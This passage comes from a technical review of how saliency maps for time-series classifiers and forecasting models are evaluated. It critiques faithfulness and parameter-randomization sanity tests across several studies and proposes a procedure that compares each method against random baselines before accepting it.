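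The proposed mechanism is that dropout makes a network rely less on any single feature, which suits TI, while weight decay makes it rely on fewer features, which suits TS. The first half of this is hard to reconcile with how TI works. Take two invented networks and a series of ten steps, each with the value 1. One network computes $s = 4x_3 - 2$ and the other adds up eight of the steps, multiplies the sum by 0.5 and subtracts 2. Both start with a probability of 0.881, and both have a correct map. If we replace two steps with zero for TI and a stretch of three used steps (or step 3 and its neighbours) for TS, the scores are:

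| | TI | TS |
|---|---|---|
| Network that uses one step | -0.373 | 0.762 |
| Network that uses eight steps | -0.810 | 0.258 |

Spreading the evidence makes both scores worse, so dropout should have lowered TI if that were its only effect. The $\ell_2$ result does not quite match the prediction either. Löffler and colleagues expected $\ell_2$ to make features similarly important and so affect TI and TS about equally, but it favoured TS.

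Dropout may also have changed how confident the networks were. Lower confidence improves TI for the same map and leaves less room for a drop in TS, which would produce the observed pattern for dropout even if the network used the same features. Reporting the average original probability next to each score would show whether confidence changed.

Accuracy was a poor guide to faithfulness. Dropout reliably raised accuracy on NATOPS, but TI did not consistently improve with it. When accuracy fell, TI usually got worse too. Strong $\ell_1$ regularization left the FordA network no better than chance, and Löffler and colleagues could not compute a meaningful faithfulness score for it.

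The same saliency method can get quite different faithfulness scores on two networks with the same accuracy. The scores therefore need to be computed again after a network is retrained, even if its accuracy hasn't changed.

### Whether low correlation proves independence

Löffler and colleagues cite the low Pearson correlations between their scores as proof that each score measures an independent quality, and they keep this claim in a later revision of the article.

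The low correlations do support their practical advice. If sanity predicted TI well, computing both would waste effort. But Pearson correlation only detects relationships that roughly follow a straight line. Imagine three methods:

| Method | Sanity | TI |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the input | -0.90 | -0.70 |
| Marks the right points | -0.45 | -0.40 |
| Returns noise | 0 | -0.70 |

The correlation is exactly zero, even though each sanity score corresponds to only one TI score. A curved relationship like this is plausible, because noise improves sanity and ruins faithfulness. Löffler and colleagues also plotted the scores against each other. A strong curve would be visible in that plot, but differences between methods and datasets could easily hide a weak one.

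Measurement error also lowers correlations. If random error makes up 70% of the variance in one score and 60% in another, a true correlation of 0.9 will appear as about 0.31. The sanity score has measurement error from the random draw of parameters, and TI has it from the replacement value.

A low correlation between two scores does not prove that they measure different qualities. The clearest counterexample is TI and TS, which are both meant to measure faithfulness but favour different methods.

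### A second benchmark with different tests

In *Time to Focus* (2022), Mercier, Bhatt and colleagues compared twelve saliency methods on a one-dimensional version of AlexNet, an image network with five convolutional and three fully connected layers. They also used six datasets, but only FordA appears in both studies. The others include ECG5000 (heartbeats), FaceDetection (brain recordings with 144 channels) and CharacterTrajectories (pen movements). They computed most scores on 100 test series per dataset.

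The randomization test compared maps by Spearman rank correlation instead of SSIM. It randomized layers from the top down, from the bottom up, and one at a time. When upper layers were randomized, Guided Backpropagation's maps stayed close to the originals, while the correlation for the other methods dropped by 0.5 or more. Randomizing the layer nearest the input made all the maps unrelated to the originals.

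The studies by Mercier and colleagues and by Löffler and colleagues have five methods in common, and their results for these agree. Saliency maps from Gradient, Integrated Gradients, LIME and Kernel SHAP change strongly when the network's upper layers are randomized, while maps from Guided Backpropagation do not. The two studies used different networks, different similarity measures and mostly different data, so this pattern is probably not specific to one set-up. Mercier and colleagues did not test LRP or GradCAM, so their results cannot confirm the low sanity of LRP.

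The paper shows the randomization results only for CharacterTrajectories and reports that the other datasets gave similar ones. This is useful evidence for heartbeats because the ECG5000 network worked well, with an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.94. The evidence for brain recordings is weaker because the FaceDetection network had an F1 score of only 0.60 on a two-class task, so it had learned little for the randomization to remove.

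Mercier and colleagues also ran the test with a network trained on shuffled labels, whose maps had rank correlations of only about 0.05 to 0.2 with those of the original network. The correlations for Integrated Gradients, GradientSHAP, gradient times input and Guided Backpropagation were about three times as high as those for Gradient and Kernel SHAP. The first three multiply by the input or by its difference from a baseline. Both networks receive the same inputs and baselines, so these methods' maps should be a little more similar.

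Rank correlation can be low even when a map has not changed in a way that matters. Anomaly, one of the datasets used by Mercier and colleagues, has three channels and 50 steps, and a single unusual point can decide the class. Suppose a map marks that point and gives the other 149 meaningless small values. If randomization leaves the peak in place and reshuffles the rest, the expected rank correlation is only about 0.02, although a reader would see the same peak in both maps. In the example maps that Mercier and colleagues print for one anomaly, most methods still marked it after many upper layers were randomized.

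Random sampling probably explains part of the drop for Kernel SHAP. Mercier and colleagues measured how much each map changes when the input changes slightly, using one series per dataset. On five of the six datasets, the value was 0.89 to 1.09 for Kernel SHAP and 0.08 to 0.22 for Gradient. If these are changes relative to the size of the map, Kernel SHAP's map changed by about its own size although neither the network nor the series had changed much. In that case, a large change after randomization is weak evidence that the map depends on the network's parameters. Löffler and colleagues counted Kernel SHAP as robust, but their formula uses the absolute change, so a map with small values can look robust even if it is noisy.

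### Restoring points instead of removing them

The two studies agree less on faithfulness. Mercier and colleagues started with a flat line at zero and restored the original measurements in order of relevance. They recorded how many they had to restore before the network's predictions matched the original ones for 90% of the series. These are the percentages for eight of the methods on five datasets (UWave contains hand gestures), where a lower number is better:

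| Method | FordA | ECG5000 | Character-Trajectories | Face-Detection | UWave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided Backpropagation | 33 | 13 | 17 | 2 | 11 |
| Occlusion | 43 | 9 | 19 | 16 | 33 |
| Feature Ablation | 44 | 6 | 15 | 25 | 26 |
| Gradient times input | 69 | 18 | 16 | 26 | 12 |
| Integrated Gradients | 70 | 11 | 12 | 63 | 12 |
| LIME | 79 | 8 | 15 | 49 | 13 |
| Gradient | 88 | 32 | 34 | 48 | 20 |
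| Kernel SHAP | 90 | 8 | 15 | 70 | 16 |

On FordA, Guided Backpropagation needed the fewest restored points, although its maps depend little on the network's upper layers. This may be partly because the test rewards maps that mark large values. In normally distributed noise, the largest third of the measurements by absolute size contains about 81% of the variance, so restoring the largest values first quickly brings back most of the signal, whichever network is used. Multiplying the gradient by the input also favours large values, and it beat the plain gradient on all five datasets.

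Some of this advantage is legitimate because, when the starting point is zero, the effect of restoring a measurement depends on its size as well as on the gradient. Ranking measurements by absolute value alone would show how much of each score comes from the signal. The published comparison includes neither this baseline nor a random order.

Integrated Gradients needed fewer points than Gradient on four of the five datasets, but Löffler and colleagues placed it below average on TI. The tests measure different things, since restoring one copy of a repeated pattern may recover the prediction while removing one may change nothing. The networks and most of the datasets also differ, so the published results cannot show which difference explains the disagreement. Running both tests on one FordA network would be an easy way to find out.

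Mercier and colleagues also computed infidelity, which measures the error between the output changes a map implies and the model's actual output changes. On FordA, the twelve methods scored between 1.354 and 1.399, a range of about 3%. The largest range was about 16%, on CharacterTrajectories. Such different maps would be unlikely to score this similarly if the map contributed much to the score. Most of the score probably comes from the size of the output change, which is the same for every method. Scoring an all-zero map would confirm or refute this.

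Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *GRAIL*, show that a score can depend strongly on how a test removes parts of the input. Their method assigns relevance to whole regions of a series and represents a missing region with a realistic generated substitute. They scored it with one test that removes regions in a similar way and another that uses less realistic replacements. On 24 FordA recordings, the method scored 0.864 on the first test and 0.048 on the second. On 24 Wafer recordings, it scored 0.542 and -0.079. The gap was smaller on 100 heart recordings, where it scored 0.828 and 0.374. A high score is weaker evidence of faithfulness when the test closely resembles the method than when the test was designed independently.

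### Forecasting

A forecasting network predicts future values instead of a class, so a faithfulness test measures how much the forecast changes. *How Faithful Is Attribution for Sales Forecasting?* (Kechyn, 2026) tested a convolutional network that predicts 16 days of grocery sales from the previous 90. The test used a random sample of 30 of the 174,685 combinations of shop and product that the network covers.

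The deletion test masks the inputs in order of relevance and measures how far the forecast moves, compared with masking in random order. The insertion test starts from a blank input and measures how quickly restoring the inputs recovers the forecast. The relevance order beat the random order on both:

| Test | Average lead over random order | Standard deviation between series | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
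| Deletion | 0.217 | 0.24 | 0.00003 |
| Insertion | 0.271 | 0.44 | 0.003 |

The low p-values mean that the average lead is unlikely to be due to chance, but the map for any particular product may still be unfaithful. If the leads follow a normal distribution, the relevance order did worse than random for about 18% of the series on deletion and 27% on insertion. A shop manager looking at one forecast can't tell from the average whether that product is among them.

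It is also not entirely clear what the faithfulness test evaluated. Kechyn proposes to split each forecast among a few groups of inputs, such as the recent trend and promotions, by revealing the groups one at a time. The test ranks single inputs, apparently with a SHAP estimator, so its result lends little support to the split into groups. That split also depends on the order in which the groups are revealed.

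Random order is an easy baseline to beat in forecasting. Recent days usually matter more than distant ones, so a rule that ranks the latest days first would probably also beat random order, without using the network. Comparing the relevance order with this rule would show whether the map adds anything beyond recency.

The same problem affects a study of MOMENT, a large forecasting model trained in advance on many series. Li, Ravikiran and Gautam (2026), in *NVExplain*, replaced the highest-ranked of the last 128 time steps with the dataset's mean. They counted a forecast step as passed if its value changed by more than a set amount and by clearly more than after control replacements. These are the percentages of forecast steps that passed, on data about electrical transformers (ETTh1), exchange rates, influenza and weather:

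| Data | Random map | Attention weights | Integrated Gradients | TimeSHAP | Semantic flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 13.9 | 21.8 | 83.8 | 99.1 | 99.1 |
| Exchange rates | 17.3 | 13.3 | 83.8 | 67.6 | 88.9 |
| Influenza | 17.0 | 15.6 | 76.1 | 44.4 | 67.1 |
| Weather | 7.4 | 54.2 | 48.5 | 64.8 | 96.3 |

TimeSHAP adapts SHAP to sequences, and Li and colleagues propose a method called semantic flow. Their "sanity-check" is a random map, which is different from randomizing the model's parameters.

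The results for attention suggest that a random map can be too weak a baseline. On ETTh1, replacing the steps with the highest attention changed the forecast by 0.229 on the cumulative measure, about twice as much as random replacement (0.115). But replacing the steps with the lowest attention changed it by 0.316, so even the reversed ranking beat the random map. This is probably because neighbouring steps have similar attention weights, so replacing steps by attention removes connected stretches, while replacing them at random removes scattered points. GradCAM's lead on TI may have the same cause. A random map made of connected blocks would be a fairer comparison for smooth maps.

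Semantic flow has a more basic problem, because its printed formula ranks past time steps in the same order for every series and every model, apart from ties. The method measures how much the model's internal state changes as the input window moves forward by one step. The formula scores the past time step with index $j$ by adding up $j$ of these changes, each multiplied by a positive weight. No term can be negative, so the score never falls as $j$ grows.

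The pass rate depends only on this order. If the software follows the printed formula, a fixed rule that ignores the model would have exactly the same pass rate, including the 96.3% on the weather data. The example map for that dataset is consistent with this, since its relevance is concentrated on recent steps and fades smoothly. Randomizing MOMENT's parameters and comparing the order of the steps before and after would expose the problem, because the rank correlation would be 1.

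## Accepting or rejecting a map on its two scores

A good faithfulness score is not enough to accept a map, because a method can score well on a faithfulness test without using the model, as the printed formula for semantic flow shows. Löffler and colleagues avoid maps that score low on either faithfulness or sanity.

### Why both scores are required

Suppose an engineer wants to claim that a network's prediction for an engine recording rests on steps 210 to 260, because a saliency map marks them. The argument for requiring both scores has two premises and a conclusion:

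1. Everything the network learned in training is in its parameters. If a method returns the same map when the parameters are random, the map carries no information about what the network learned.
2. If a prediction rests on certain inputs, removing them should change it. If the engineer can remove the map's highest-ranked points without any effect, the map has not marked what the prediction rests on.
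3. The map supports the claim only if it carries information about the trained network and also marks the inputs that matter to it. Failing either test is therefore enough to withdraw that support.

The first premise is hard to dispute, but it applies only to a map that doesn't change at all. A sanity score of -0.6 usually means the map changed somewhat, and the premise doesn't specify how much change is enough. The second premise has exceptions, since the network may have a redundant copy of the evidence.

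### The four combinations

| | High faithfulness | Low faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| **High sanity** | The map depends on the parameters and marks influential points. Accept it if it also clearly beats random maps. | The map may be noise, or it may depend on the parameters but mark the wrong points. |
| **Low sanity** | The map may follow peaks in the input that the network also uses. | The map may follow features of the input that the network ignores. |

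A method can have low sanity and high faithfulness when the network happens to rely on the most conspicuous parts of the input. Suppose a method returns the absolute values of the four measurements as its map for the invented network, which adds those absolute values and subtracts 3. The method never uses the network, so its sanity score is -1. But for the loud recording (2.5, -0.4, 1.5, -0.6), it ranks the points correctly. Replacing the top two with zero lowers the probability from 0.881 to 0.378 and then to 0.119, which gives a TI of -0.459.

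Suppose a retrained network uses only the second measurement, with $s = -5x_2$. The probability is again 0.881. The method returns the same map as before, with the second measurement ranked last. Replacing the top two points now has no effect, and TI drops to -0.881.

This example helps to answer an objection from Binder and colleagues, who point out that randomization produces an implausible network and that the test seems unrelated to any use of a well-trained one. But the test shows whether the map would change if the network had learned something else, which matters whenever someone retrains it.

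A low sanity score is less of a problem if the engineer cares about only one network and has just measured the map as faithful on it. The perturbation test shows that the marked points matter to that network, however the method found them. Löffler and colleagues write that maps with a low score on either test do not reflect the model's behaviour, but this is too strong here because the map does agree with the network's behaviour. The evidence for that agreement comes from the perturbation test, so the engineer would have to repeat the test after any retraining.

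Noise easily produces a high sanity score with a low faithfulness score, but a simple programming error can too. Suppose a bug shifts every map by 50 steps, moving the marked steps from 210–260 to 260–310. The maps of the trained and randomized networks shift together, so their similarity hardly changes, and only the faithfulness score would reveal the mistake.

A mild version of this error can occur without a bug. The FCN of Löffler and colleagues uses unpadded convolutions, which shorten a 500-step recording to 486 steps. When GradCAM stretches its map back to 500 steps, relevance near either end can land about seven steps from the centre of the measurements that produced it.

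### Checks before rejecting a map

A test can also make good maps look random. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, tested saliency maps of a transformer that classifies breast MRI scans. They deleted patches of each scan in order of relevance and measured the area under the curve of remaining confidence, where lower is better. These are the results for a random map, GradCAM and HiResCAM, a variant that multiplies gradients and activations point by point:

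| Map | Black patches | Scan's minimum intensity | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| GradCAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

Both methods clearly beat random when attention masking removed patches entirely from the transformer's computation. When patches were replaced with black, a value far outside the range of the data, neither method clearly differed from random, so someone who used only black patches would have rejected both.

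Convolutional networks have no equivalent of attention masking, but replacing patches with the scan's own minimum value also distinguished the maps from random ones. The network classified only 57% of the 116 test scans correctly, so the ranking of methods may not hold for better networks. The experiment still shows that the test itself can cause a low score, so a low score leaves a map unsupported but doesn't prove it false.

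Before rejecting a map for low sanity, one should check the following:

- **Did randomization change the network's output?** If the class scores stay close to the originals, a correct map should not change much either.
- **Is the map still similar when every layer is random?** Trained lower layers can no longer explain the similarity at that stage.
- **Does the similarity come from points that cannot matter?** Binder and colleagues suggest tracing the lower layers' activations back to the input and comparing the maps only at inputs that contribute to them. For networks with skip connections, they suggest leaving out the relevance that passes through those connections. They admit that such refinements are hard to define in general and have to suit each architecture.
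- **Could flat stretches or the scaling of the maps have raised SSIM?**

For low faithfulness, the checks are different:

- **Does another replacement value give the same result?** It should lie within the range of the data, and one should compute the degradation score as well as TI.
- **Does the probability fall after more replacements?** A late drop suggests a backup copy of the evidence.
- **Does the map explain the class whose probability the test records?** When Poolpol and colleagues averaged GradCAM's maps over all three classes, using absolute gradients, its deletion score rose from 0.336 to 0.475, not far from the random map's 0.512.
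- **Is the method short of samples?** LIME and Kernel SHAP may improve with more of them.
- **Does the low average come from one class?** The replacement value may be evidence for that class.

If the score stays low after these checks, it is reasonable to reject the map for this network.

### The TCN on FordB

Löffler and colleagues demonstrate their rule on the TCN trained on FordB. Guided Backpropagation, Guided GradCAM and LRP fail on sanity, and Kernel SHAP scores poorly on faithfulness. Gradient, Integrated Gradients and LIME rank highest and are accepted. They do not say whether SmoothGrad or GradCAM should be accepted at this step.

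Maps of random relevances also have high sanity, and their TI is 0.57. A rule that required a sanity score near 0 and a TI above 0.5 would accept them, so passing both tests is not enough to justify accepting a map. Löffler and colleagues call this TI relatively high, take it as a hint that the other methods' faithfulness is not entirely reliable, and ask for further tests. They also suggest comparing absolute scores with a random baseline, and leave the random maps' high scores for future work.

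Judging the three survivors requires knowing both how far they score above the random maps' average of 0.57 and how much the random scores vary. Suppose one survivor scored 0.62. If twenty sets of random maps scored between 0.56 and 0.58, its lead would be clear. If they scored between 0.50 and 0.64, the lead could easily be due to chance.

The rejections need checking too. Part of LRP's map could stay the same because the TCN's residual blocks carry part of the signal past the randomized parameters. Comparing the TCN's outputs before and after randomization would show whether this, rather than a fault in LRP, explains LRP's low sanity score.

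Kernel SHAP may have had too few samples. Löffler and colleagues used 1,000 per recording and divided each series into 50 groups of neighbouring steps, which would be ten steps per group on FordB. They observed that it seemed to assign relevance at random on the screwdriver recordings, which is what too few samples would produce. Rerunning it with 10,000 samples would test this.

Accepting Gradient for this TCN is no reason to trust it on other networks. In the networks that Baer and colleagues tested, Gradient often ranked points no better than a random order. For InceptionTime on FordB, its degradation scores for class 1 were mostly negative when they replaced points with a local mean. They used a different score as well as different networks, so their results do not contradict the TCN result.

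### A procedure for accepting a method

Löffler and colleagues rank methods relative to one another and give no universal threshold. A ranking always has a top, even if every map is bad, so a decision to accept also needs a comparison with chance. The following procedure adds such a comparison to their advice:

1. **Choose the faithfulness score from the data.** Use TI unless connected patterns are essential to the task. Make this choice before seeing any scores, along with the replacement values and the settings of each saliency method.
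2. **Set the cut-offs in advance.** For example, one might require that a method's average TI beat at least 95% of the random baselines in every class, and that the average SSIM after full randomization be below 0.5. These numbers are arbitrary, but fixing them early prevents anyone from adjusting them to save a favourite method.
3. **Score many random maps.** Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues did this for images in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (2019), using 100 random pixel orders to estimate both the baseline and its uncertainty.
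4. **Add a baseline that follows the input.** Tomsett and colleagues included an edge detector, which does not use the network at all. When they replaced the least relevant pixels first, it was among the two best-scoring methods. For a time series, the absolute values of the measurements could serve the same purpose.
5. **Randomize the parameters several times.** One draw may be unusual.
6. **Report the spread and each class separately.** Subtract the random baseline's score from the method's score for each recording, then give the average and standard deviation of these differences for every class.
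7. **Compare methods only on the same dataset and network.** Repeat the procedure after retraining.

If no method passes, Löffler and colleagues suggest changing the regularization. This may produce a network that is easier to explain, but it is a different network, so its scores don't justify accepting the original network's maps. An engineer who tries many settings will also find some that score well by chance, so it is better to set some recordings aside and use them only for the final scores.

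### Why an average does not certify one map

A method can beat random maps on average and still do worse than them on many recordings. Suppose its average lead on FordB's 810 test recordings is 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error is $0.3/\sqrt{810} \approx 0.011$, so the lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. But if the leads follow a normal distribution, the method does worse than random maps on about 43% of the recordings.

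Tomsett and colleagues distinguish the faithfulness of a method from that of a single map, and point out that people who act on individual predictions usually need to know the second. They compared four saliency methods and the edge detector on 10,000 small photographs, using one convolutional network. For each photograph, they ranked the methods by their scores. They then measured how well these rankings agreed, using Krippendorff's alpha:

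$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement between the rankings and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 if every photograph gives the same ranking and about 0 if the rankings are random.

The highest alpha in their tests was 0.48, and researchers often regard values below 0.65 as unreliable. Part of that agreement came from the edge detector, which consistently ranked low in that test. Without it, alpha fell to 0.37, and when they replaced pixels with random colours instead of the mean, it fell to 0.13. The method with the best average is therefore often not the best for a given photograph. *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations* (2024) describes the opposite case, in which the ranking is the same for most test images and so very probably holds for new ones.

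A low alpha doesn't mean that most of the maps are wrong, because alpha also falls when two methods are equally good and chance decides which ranks higher on each photograph. Tomsett and colleagues present their results as an illustration of what can go wrong, not as a general finding about saliency scores.

They also found that the scores of different methods tended to rise and fall together. When they replaced the most relevant pixels first, the average rank correlation between methods was 0.47 to 0.67, not counting the edge detector. Some images apparently suit the test better than others, so a single map's score is hard to interpret without the scores of other maps of the same input.

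Someone who has to rely on one map, say of a FordB recording, can compare its TI with that of 100 random maps of the same recording. If only three of the random maps do as well, the marked points probably matter more than most. With 100 replacements per map, this takes about 10,000 runs of the network, which is feasible for a small network. The result still depends on the replacement value, so a second value is worth trying.

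Ordinary evaluations already produce much of this information. *Learnable Time-Frequency Masks for Explaining Time-Series Classifiers* (2026), for example, computes its scores for each sample and then averages them over the test set. Keeping the individual scores would show which recordings have doubtful maps.

### Scores that depend on the first two

Class sensitivity measures how much the maps for the most likely and least likely classes differ. It is the negative of their cosine similarity, so a higher score is better. Löffler and colleagues consider it meaningful only if the maps are both faithful and sane. Two maps of independent random values around zero score near 0, which looks better than the score of a correct method whose maps for the two classes share many points.

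Low class sensitivity may be correct even for an accepted method. Suppose one network computes the class scores $P^1 = 3x_3$ and $P^0 = x_3$, and another computes $P^1 = x_3$ and $P^0 = -x_3$. The difference is $2x_3$ in both, so the networks always give the same probabilities. But when the first network predicts class 1, its Gradient maps for the two classes point in the same direction and score -1, while those of the second point in opposite directions and score +1. On FordB, Löffler and colleagues drop Integrated Gradients at this step because of its lower class sensitivity, which is weaker evidence against a method than failing either of the first two tests.

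Löffler and colleagues measure stability by comparing the maps of same-class recordings with dynamic time warping, which stretches the time axis to line up similar shapes. A method that always marked steps 210 to 260 would have perfect stability, regardless of which steps the network used. They therefore assume that the method is faithful, and that the method and the network are robust to small changes in the input. If these assumptions hold, low stability can mean that the network uses different evidence in different recordings.

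Localization also requires faithful maps, since an unfaithful map can fall inside the labelled segment just because the saliency method is biased. If a faithful map marks points outside the segment, the network may have learned a shortcut, or the label may be wrong.

In the screwdriver recordings, Löffler and colleagues found more relevance in the middle of the labelled segments than at either end, and suggested that the annotators had marked longer stretches than necessary. But a method whose relevance fades towards the ends of a segment would produce the same pattern even if every label were correct. Before shortening the labels, one would have to show that removing the measurements near the ends hardly affects the network's predictions.
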